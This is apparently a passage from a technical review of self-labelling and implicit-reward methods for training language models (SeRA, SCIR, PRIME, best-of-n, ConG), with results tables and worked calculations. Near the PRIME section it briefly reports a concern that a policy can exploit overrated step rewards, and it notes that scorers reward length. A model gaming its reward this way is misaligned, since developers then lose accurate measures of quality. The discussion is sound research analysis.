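They set γ to 0.3, which gives the latest update 70% of the weight. Their main runs stop after three rounds, so the average affects only the last one. In that round, γ = 0 would reproduce DICE's score. Setting γ = 0.5 would rank responses as SPA does, because the two weighted logarithms would add up to half the total change in log-probability since the supervised model. The average is a compromise between these two choices of reference model. Values of γ from 0.1 to 0.5 gave better policies than 0.7 or 0.9.

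### SeRA's results

Ko and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and asked Claude 3 to compare each model's responses with the supervised model's. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval prompts. Repeated DPO goes through the seed pairs three times and updates the reference model after each round.

| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B | Pythia 2.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1 | 53.0 | 71.4 |
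| Repeated DPO | 64.5 | 63.2 | 89.0 |
| SeRA | 74.2 | 70.7 | 86.9 |
| SeRA with more self-labelled pairs | 70.0 | 77.4 | 92.7 |

With equal amounts of data, SeRA beat repeated DPO by 7 to 10 points on the two small models but trailed it by about 2 points on Mistral. The setup in the last row keeps the filtered seed pairs and adds 2N self-labelled ones, so it trains on 2.7 times as much data per round. On Mistral, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.5% to 27.3%. The judge was instructed to ignore length, but the win rates were not statistically corrected for it, so longer responses may explain part of the gain.

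Two smaller experiments on TinyLlama tested filtering with and without self-labelling. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 63.0% with repeated DPO, 65.4% with filtered seed pairs alone and 66.1% with both filtered and self-labelled pairs. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the win rates were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%. Self-labelled pairs added 0.7 and 1.7 points, and on HH-RLHF most of SeRA's gain came from dropping outside labels that conflicted with the policy's implicit reward.

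SeRA also takes little compute to score its pairs. On Mistral, labelling with the implicit reward took 4.3 hours, while prompting the model as a judge took 54.6 hours and produced a weaker policy.

### Tests with flipped labels

To test the filter directly, Ko and colleagues randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and retrained TinyLlama. They also tested two variants of DPO for noisy labels. cDPO softens every label by a fixed amount, which makes it equivalent to CREAM's loss with a constant C. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed share of flipped labels. The table again gives win rates over the supervised model on AlpacaEval prompts.

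| Training | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1 | 50.2 | 48.6 |
| Repeated DPO | 64.5 | 57.0 | 47.8 |
| cDPO | not reported | 47.8 | 44.9 |
| rDPO | not reported | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| IPO | 54.1 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| SeRA | 74.2 | 71.2 | 66.1 |

SeRA lost only 8 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, and still did better than ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. With 20% flipped, rDPO did almost as well as SeRA. Softening all labels equally did not help in this test, which suggests that CREAM's benefit comes from something other than resistance to random flips, such as limiting how far each round moves the policy.

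In the IPO row, the win rate rose by 13.5 points when Ko and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels, so either the settings differed between the experiments or single runs vary a great deal. The order of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than the exact gaps between them.

Random flips are also the easiest errors for this filter to catch, because a flipped label contradicts the pattern in the thousands of other pairs the policy trains on. Ko and colleagues rely on neural networks learning clear patterns before memorising exceptions, so after one pass through the data, the policy should still score the better response higher in a flipped pair. By the same reasoning, more passes would weaken that protection, because the policy would start to memorise the flipped labels too.

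More importantly, the flipped labels were in the seed data, so the test shows that a policy can find errors in labels someone else made, but not whether it can find errors in its own.

### Agreement between two kinds of internal labeller

A policy trained with DPO can label a pair in two ways, through its implicit reward or through a prompt that asks it to judge. If the two methods make different mistakes, a label they agree on should be more reliable. Zhou and colleagues compared the two labels while training Mistral 7B in a self-rewarding loop that used the labels from the judging prompt. On new pairs, the two labels conflicted 49.5% of the time in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

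The implicit reward and the judge disagreed on about half the pairs, as often as two coin flips would. If their errors are independent, at least one of them must have been labelling at chance. The judge probably was, since it ranked only about 50% of the RewardBench test pairs correctly. In that case, keeping only the pairs on which the two agree discards about half the data at random and leaves the accuracy of the remaining labels unchanged.

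Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), therefore trains the two labellers to agree before relying on their agreement. At every training step, it does the following:

1. The implicit reward gives a probability that the first response is better.
2. The policy judges the same pair with four prompts, made from two wordings and both orders of the responses. SCIR averages the four probabilities.
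3. If either labeller is more than 70% confident, a consistency loss pulls the other towards it and rewards a confident answer.
4. If both labellers prefer the same response, the policy also trains on the pair with DPO.

The labels are never more than one step old, unlike those in DICE, where one policy labels the data for an entire round.

SCIR's length-controlled win rate of 24.92%, against 14.15% for the implicit reward alone, supports using agreement, but part of the gain must come from elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues repeated only the third round without the agreement filter, the win rate was 22.43%, still well above the 18.49% at the end of the second round. Without the consistency loss it was 22.69%, so each component contributed about 2 points in that round. Responses also doubled in length over the three rounds, from 953 to 1,941 characters.

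Two labellers trained to agree may settle on the same mistake, and their agreement would then no longer indicate that a label is correct. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence against this. On RewardBench, the labels on which both labellers agreed were more accurate than those either labeller produced alone. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the accuracy of these agreed labels rose over the rounds with consistency training and fell without it. But RewardBench contains other models' responses, so this doesn't rule out shared mistakes on the policy's own responses.

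### Responses from an older model

Another safeguard makes the pairs easier to label instead of filtering the labels. In temporal self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues take rejected responses from the initial model, then train a temporary "future" policy on the resulting pairs and sample from it. If the future policy's best response beats the current policy's best, that response becomes the preferred one. The real policy then trains on the improved pairs.

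Two rounds of this method took about as much compute as four rounds of the ordinary loop, and on Llama 3.1 8B they reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, compared with 19.92%. Most of the improvement came from using the old model for rejected responses. Gains on other models ranged from almost nothing on a 3B Llama to 12 points on Qwen2.5 7B. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a loop that already improves the model, because it amplifies that improvement.

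Pairing a response from the current policy π with one from the initial model π₀ has been tested with a prompted judge, but it may transfer poorly to the implicit reward. With π₀ as its reference, the implicit reward ranks responses to a prompt by log(π / π₀). Over responses from π, the average of this log ratio is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, and over responses from π₀ it is minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. The implicit reward therefore tends to favour the current policy's responses whether or not they are better. The pairs would have wide margins, but the labels would mostly reflect which model wrote each response.

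### Errors that successive policies share

All these methods treat agreement or a large margin as evidence that a label is right. How much evidence agreement provides depends on why labels go wrong. As a calculated example, not an experimental result, suppose a policy's score for a pair is the true difference in quality plus an error of the same typical size, both normally distributed. The policy then ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If the previous policy is equally accurate but shares part of that error, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

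| Share of error variance in common | Pairs on which the policies agree | Correct labels among those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 88% |
| Half | 77% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% |
| All | 100% | 75% |

When the two policies' errors are independent, a label that both support is right 88% of the time. As the shared part of their errors grows, the policies agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right. CREAM's weight moves in the wrong direction here because it is highest when the policies are least independent.

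CREAM's measurements seem closer to the bottom of the table. If two policies each ranked 70% of pairs correctly and agreed on 92%, both would be right on 66% of pairs and both wrong on 26%. The labels they agreed on would be right 72% of the time, only slightly better than the 70% for all labels. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different sets of pairs.

SeRA's policies also agree on most judgements. Each round selects 70% of the seed pairs, and the overlap Ko and colleagues report implies that about 95% of the selected pairs stayed the same between rounds, compared with 70% for two random selections of that size. Averaging the rewards with γ at 0.3 changed only about 3% of the selection, so it had little chance to cancel errors. Even TinyLlama, Pythia and Mistral chose largely the same pairs. This may be because some preferences are clearer than others or because all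 three models learned the same biases from UltraFeedback, and the overlap can't show which.

Filtering for large margins can make more of the labels correct without removing a systematic bias. Suppose all the error in the calculation above comes from a bias towards long responses. Keeping the 30% of pairs with the largest margins would raise the share of correct labels from 75% to 92.5%, but it would also almost double the average gaps in both quality and length. Length would be rewarded as consistently as quality, so the policy would learn both. Random errors follow no pattern across pairs, so the policy has much less to learn from them.

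Ko and colleagues found that filtering by margin reduced the link between length and implicit reward on TinyLlama, while the reward still tracked GPT-4's scores closely. This is evidence that the filter can weaken length bias. However, they measured this link on preferred responses from the dataset, and the implicit reward's length bias is usually much stronger on responses that the policy writes.

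A second, independent labeller would help most where the policies make the same errors. Wang, He and colleagues tried one in CREAM's first round, replacing the previous policy with the external baseline's labeller and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 48.83% to 50.16% on Llama 2 but hardly changed on Llama 3, going from 81.72% to 81.58%. Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the labeller's quality in the temporal loop, where an outside judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as self-judging and one with 13 billion did clearly better.

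Human labels can also supply this check, but their usefulness depends on which pairs people label. CoAct uses human annotation for examples where the model's judgements are inconsistent. This is a good way to resolve close calls, but a shared bias produces consistent judgements, so people would rarely see the pairs it affects. To find such a bias, a developer would need people to label a random sample of the pairs on which the policies agree.

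## Can the implicit reward rerank samples or guide other kinds of training?

The implicit reward can improve a model's answers without further training. The model writes several responses to a question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. On mathematics problems, this has worked about as well as selection by explicit reward models. The implicit reward can also score unfinished responses, which makes it useful for search and reinforcement learning. In many of these uses, however, the model no longer labels itself, because the score comes from another model or is repeatedly corrected using checked answers.

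### Best-of-n at answer time

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. When the implicit reward is the scorer, this selects the response with the largest log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). DICE uses the same kind of ranking to build training pairs. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the model on the result, so a scoring mistake makes one answer worse but doesn't affect later labels.

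The response with the highest implicit reward is often not the most probable one. In the worked example in the first section, the policy was about 55 times as likely to generate response 2 as response 1, but response 1 had the higher implicit reward. The two rankings can differ because the log-ratio measures how much more probable DPO made a response, whereas likelihood favours short and conventional text.

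The main drawback is the extra compute. Both the policy and the reference model must process every response, whereas an explicit reward model needs one pass. If the policy generated the responses, it has already computed its part of the score, so only the reference pass remains.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much GPU time scoring adds, using a separate 8-billion-parameter scorer. (These are not the Yuan and colleagues who studied self-rewarding models.) When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, generation and scoring together took 3.0 times as much GPU time as generation alone, compared with 2.0 times for a scorer that uses one network. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them, the figures were 1.22 and 1.11. They used faster software for generation than for scoring, so a tuned system would probably have a lower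 overhead.

### How far selection can move the answers

Best-of-n can only change a model's behaviour by a limited amount. If a share u of the policy's samples score lower than a given response, that response wins when the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). The response could be any of the n samples, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1), which is at most n.

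The KL divergence from the policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so

KL divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This assumes that no two responses have the same score. Ties can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound in general. It gives 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

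The bound doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. Picking the best of n samples also never multiplies a response's probability by more than n. A response that the policy writes 1% of the time has at most a 15% chance of being selected from 16 samples, however much the scorer overrates it. A self-labelled round of DPO has no such limit, because the loss on hard labels keeps falling as the margin grows.

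### Results on mathematics problems

Yuan and colleagues tested several scorers on 500 problems from MATH. They built the implicit rewards from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each, and marked each solution right or wrong by checking it against the known answer. They trained one version with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions. They trained others on single solutions with KTO and cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, because neither method needs pairs.

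Each scorer then chose among solutions from three generators. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions for n = 4, 16 and 64.

| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 63.2 | 44.6 | 9.6 |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 71.8 / 71.2 / 72.2 | 54.0 / 55.4 / 57.0 | 18.6 / 24.4 / 28.8 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 70.6 / 67.0 / 67.2 | 52.6 / 54.4 / 53.0 | 18.8 / 24.0 / 28.0 |
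| Implicit reward, KTO | 72.6 / 67.0 / 67.2 | 49.6 / 51.8 / 50.8 | 15.6 / 18.4 / 18.6 |
| Skywork, explicit, scores whole solutions | 70.4 / 72.6 / 72.0 | 49.0 / 50.4 / 48.2 | 16.0 / 19.6 / 23.4 |
| RLHFlow, explicit, scores steps | 70.8 / 71.0 / 71.2 | 51.8 / 52.0 / 50.6 | 19.4 / 25.2 / 30.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, explicit, scores steps | 68.6 / 69.4 / 68.8 | 50.0 / 51.4 / 52.8 | 17.6 / 24.4 / 26.8 |

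Using any of the scorers gave higher accuracy than a single sample, and most of the gain usually came from the first four samples. The DPO version had the best average over the nine settings, at 50.4%, compared with 49.1% for RLHFlow. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 points, so many of the differences between scorers could be due to chance.

More samples sometimes lowered accuracy. With the 70B generator, the KTO version's accuracy fell from 72.6% at n = 4 to 67.0% at n = 16. A larger n would never lower expected quality if the scorer's errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. If the decline is not noise, the scorer must give its highest scores to some wrong solutions, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample. Skywork's accuracy also dipped with the 8B generator, so the problem may not be specific to implicit rewards.

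Using the scores to weight a majority vote reduces the damage. Yuan and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total, instead of returning the single highest-scoring solution. The KTO and cross-entropy versions did worse than a plain majority vote when they picked single solutions, but better when they weighted the votes.

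This experiment doesn't settle whether implicit rewards are better than explicit ones. The Skywork and RLHFlow models were trained on other data. Yuan and colleagues retrained Math-Shepherd on their own questions, but it is trained on automatically generated labels for each step, so developing it took about 39 times as much compute as developing the cross-entropy version. They did not train an ordinary explicit reward model on the same right-or-wrong labels, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

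The scorer was a separate model from all three generators, and its training labels came from known answers, so this isn't a test of self-labelling either. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment is closer, because it used the DPO policy's own implicit reward to choose among that policy's samples.

### Good scorers that answer badly

The implicit reward models are still language models, so Yuan and colleagues also had them solve the 500 problems directly.

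| Model | Accuracy when answering directly (%) | Average accuracy as a best-of-n scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| Trained with DPO | 25.8 | 50.4 |
| Trained with cross-entropy | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| Trained with KTO | 46.6 | 45.7 |

DPO produced the model that was best at scoring responses but worst at solving problems. In self-labelling, the same model does both, so training that makes its labels more accurate can also make the responses it labels worse. Developers should therefore measure label accuracy and response quality separately.

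The untrained model has no log-ratio, so it scored solutions by likelihood. Choosing solutions this way still did much better than taking a single sample, as in Huang and colleagues' work on sharpening. With 64 samples, it reached 18.4% on Mistral, 52.2% on Llama 8B and 71.0% on Llama 70B.

Likelihood alone also worked for the DPO-trained scorer. Leaving out the reference model changed the scorer's accuracy at n = 64 from 28.8% to 27.8% on Mistral, from 57.0% to 57.6% on Llama 8B and from 72.2% to 73.2% on Llama 70B. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the reference model was already good at mathematics. A correct step is then probable under both models, so dividing by the reference probability can hide the step's quality.

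With a strong starting model, a developer may be able to drop the reference model and halve the compute needed for scoring. This probably depends on the task, since labels based on likelihood alone were much worse in SPA's chat experiment.

### Scoring unfinished responses

A language model assigns a probability to each token in turn, so the implicit reward splits into a sum:

r(x, y) = Σ β log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

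Each term is the reward of one token. Adding the terms up to token t gives a score qₜ for an unfinished response. Yuan and colleagues prove that this partial score has a precise meaning:

qₜ = β log( average of exp(r / β) over continuations from the reference model )

The proof starts from exp(r / β), which for a finished response equals π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). This is the ratio for the part already written times the ratio for the rest. When the reference model writes the rest, the second ratio averages to the sum of the policy's probabilities over all continuations, which is 1. The average of exp(r / β) is therefore the ratio for the part already written.

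The partial score therefore summarises the final scores that the response could still reach. It lies between their ordinary average and their maximum. For given final scores, it moves from near the average to near the maximum as β decreases.

The identity holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones, so it guarantees that the partial score is consistent with the final implicit reward, but not that either reflects quality. It also assumes that the reference model writes the continuation. If the policy writes it, the score rises on average, because the expected log-ratio of the remaining tokens is a KL divergence and can't be negative. This makes partial responses of different lengths hard to compare, for much the same reason that the full implicit reward tends to favour long responses.

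A process reward model rates each step of a solution. In the best-of-n tests, Yuan and colleagues rated a solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4, and solution B has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. A has the higher total, 0.7 against 0.4, but B ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.1, against −0.4 for A.

A scorer can choose good solutions without locating mistakes precisely. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared scorers on ProcessBench, which tests whether they can find the step where a solution goes wrong. EurusPRM, an implicit reward model, had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms) of 31.3%. Skywork's process reward model scored 42.1% and FreePRM 53.0%. Like EurusPRM, FreePRM was trained without human step labels. It used rough labels derived from whether the final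 answer was correct, and its training allowed for noise in them. The token-level implicit reward is easy to obtain, but these results suggest that it's a poor guide to which step is wrong.

Partial scores can also make best-of-n cheaper. Ordinary best-of-n finishes every response, including those that start badly. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, use the scores to prune responses early:

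1. The generator starts several responses and pauses.
2. A DPO-trained model scores each one with a weighted sum of its token rewards.
3. The generator drops the weak ones and continues each of the others in several ways.
4. Scoring and branching repeat until the responses are complete.

TreeBoN won 65% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n on TutorEval and 63% on AlpacaFarm for the same amount of computation, where 50% would mean no difference. With 6.3% of the computation, it still won 55%. Explicit reward models seem less suited to scoring partial responses because they usually train on complete ones. When the responses were a third of their final length, an explicit model's scores correlated little with its scores for the finished text.

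TreeBoN can use any available DPO model as the scorer, so the scorer can guide the output of a different model that has had no preference training.

### PRIME and rewards that learn from checked answers

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model usually receives one reward at the end of a solution, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. This reward doesn't show which of several hundred tokens helped. Token-level rewards could, but a fixed model that assigns them becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

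PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, updates its scorer at every training step. It begins with three copies of one supervised model: the policy, the reward model and a frozen reference. Each step then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them, comparing mathematics answers with the known ones and running test cases on code.
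3. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The log-ratio between the reward model and the reference gives every token a reward.
5. The reward model trains on the results of the checks.
6. The policy trains on the token rewards and the results of the checks together.

With c as the result of the check (1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one), the loss for the reward model in step 5 is

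loss = −c log σ(r) − (1 − c) log(1 − σ(r))

This pushes the implicit reward r up for correct solutions and down for wrong ones. It doesn't need pairs.

In step 6, PRIME computes how much to encourage each token:

Aₜ = Σ γ^(s−t) (rₛ − b) + (c − c̄), summed over tokens s from t to the end

Here rₛ is the reward of token s, b is the average token reward in the other solutions to the same problem, and c̄ is the average result of their checks. The factor γ can reduce the influence of later tokens. Training encourages a token when it and the tokens after it have above-average rewards, or when the whole solution did better than the others.

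Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics and coding tests. After 240 steps, the average had risen from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with the answer checks alone. Each PRIME step took about 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. In an 800-step comparison, PRIME kept a lead of 3.7 points.

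The updates to the reward model were essential. Cui and colleagues also tried EurusPRM, which they had trained beforehand on 500,000 additional solutions from other models. When they kept it frozen, its accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong ones started high and then declined, while the updated reward models became more accurate during training. The best one started as a copy of the supervised model, so its log-ratio was initially zero for every token and everything it learned came from checks on the policy's own solutions.

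PRIME uses the same formula as DICE, but it isn't a self-labelling loop, because its reward model is a separate network from the policy and each batch brings new outside information. That information can reveal mistakes in the reward model, whereas DICE has no step that could reveal them. For example, if PRIME's reward model overrates a certain kind of wrong solution, the policy will generate more of them, the program will mark them wrong, and the reward model will learn to score them lower.

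The checks cover only a solution's result, so some risk remains in the steps leading to it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024, describes a concern behind a rival method called PURE, which is that summing imperfect step rewards compounds their errors and a policy can learn to exploit steps whose rewards are too high. PRIME sums token rewards in this way. It also needs tasks whose answers a program can check, which excludes most of the open-ended writing that DICE and SPA aim to improve.

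### DICE's reward with reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the implicit reward, but without outside checks. They trained Zephyr with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, using a reward computed from Zephyr and the supervised model that preceded it. The reward was still scoring Zephyr's own kind of response, though it stayed fixed while the policy changed.

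| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Zephyr) | 12.69 | 10.71 |
| PPO with the implicit reward | 13.32 | 8.55 |
| One round of DICE | 19.03 | 17.67 |

PPO gained 0.63 points, which is within the benchmark's noise, and the raw win rate fell. In theory, PPO and a self-labelled round of DPO should reach the same policy if both use the same β. Maximising the implicit reward with a KL penalty towards Zephyr has the exact solution π₀ × exp(d), which is the same extrapolation of the seed run that an exact DPO round produces.

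The difference must therefore come from how each method trains in practice. DICE's round had a length penalty and replayed seed pairs, and Chen and colleagues describe neither for the PPO run. A round of DICE without them scored 13.32%, coincidentally the same as the PPO run. Chen and colleagues used recommended settings for PPO and think more tuning could improve it, so this one run is weak evidence against reinforcement learning with implicit rewards.

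### Choosing which labelled pairs to train on

The implicit reward can also help a developer choose among pairs that already have labels. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the preferred response's, then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that the model learns the most from these pairs because DPO gives them the most weight.

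A Llama 3 model already trained with DPO selected the pairs, and a different model, Tulu 3 8B, was then trained on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | All pairs (%) | Random 10% (%) | 10% with the smallest gaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 |
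| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 |

The selected tenth of the data did as well as the full set or better. But a random tenth came within about 1.3 points of it on every dataset, so the data could be cut this much mostly because these datasets were larger than the model needed. The selected pairs did better than the random ones on all four datasets, so selection probably helps a little.

This is the opposite of SeRA, which keeps the pairs with the largest margins. The two methods differ most on pairs with negative gaps, where the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. Qi and colleagues rank those pairs first, as the hardest examples, while SeRA drops them as probable labelling errors. Either choice can be right, depending on how many labels are wrong. If a fifth of the labels were flipped, most of the pairs in the tenth with the smallest gaps would probably be mislabelled.

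The method therefore suits data with reliable outside labels. In a self-labelling loop, the pairs with the smallest reward gaps are near-ties, so their labels are the least trustworthy.

The gap also doesn't fully measure how useful a pair is for training, since two almost identical responses have a small gap too. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study how to choose pairs before anyone has labelled them. A model writes many responses to each prompt, and people compare only some of the possible pairs. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds depend on an information matrix, which measures how well the chosen comparisons determine the model parameters that matter for final performance. Their selection rule therefore considers all the pairs together instead of ranking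 each by its gap. People supply every label, so this method too avoids self-labelling.

### From English to other languages

Yang and colleagues' multilingual loop, by contrast, is true self-labelling. The model used preferences learned from English pairs to score its own responses in all five languages, so the loop needed no preference labels in the other four.

The loop can spread English preferences to other languages, but it can't learn preferences specific to those languages. For example, if Russian readers expect a more formal tone than the English preference data favored, the loop's labels will not reflect that expectation.

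### From a weak model to a strong one

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a small model's implicit reward to train a larger one. The method, ConG, applies the reward while the small model writes, instead of scoring finished responses. At each position, it scores a possible next token by

(1 − α) log(π / π_ref) + α log π

where π is the small model after DPO and π_ref is the same model before it. With α at 1, this is ordinary sampling. A smaller α gives more weight to the implicit reward. ConG excludes tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one, since an odd token can have a high log-ratio by accident.

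This is closely related to the earlier extrapolation. With α at 0.5, the score is half of 2 log π − log π_ref, so the small model samples at a higher temperature from a policy whose log-probabilities differ from the reference model's by twice as much as they do after DPO. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best.

The larger model first learns to imitate these responses. It then trains with DPO on pairs in which the small model's response is always preferred to the larger model's own. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

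| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| Imitating the small model's ordinary responses | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| Imitating its reward-guided responses | 38.7 | 33.7 |
| Full method, with DPO | 43.0 | 38.3 |

Using the implicit reward during sampling raised the gain from less than one point to about six, and the full method added more than four points to that. Qwen's raw win rate rose by 21.7 points, about twice the length-controlled gain, so its responses probably became longer. Accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed for either model.

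Nobody compares the two responses in a DPO pair, so the label is based on the assumption that the smaller model's response is better. The larger model will sometimes write the better answer and still learn to avoid it. ConG reduces this problem by first training the larger model to imitate the smaller one, which makes their responses more alike. ConG also worked better when the two models were closer in size.

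The larger model does not label itself here, but ConG can also use one model in both roles. The pre-DPO version of the model then learns from reward-guided responses generated by the post-DPO version. This raised Qwen2.5 3B from 13.8% to 35.9%, compared with 29.4% for ordinary DPO. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 20.2% to 34.7%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary DPO. These gains over DPO support the idea that a model often doesn't learn all it could from its preference data in a single DPO run.
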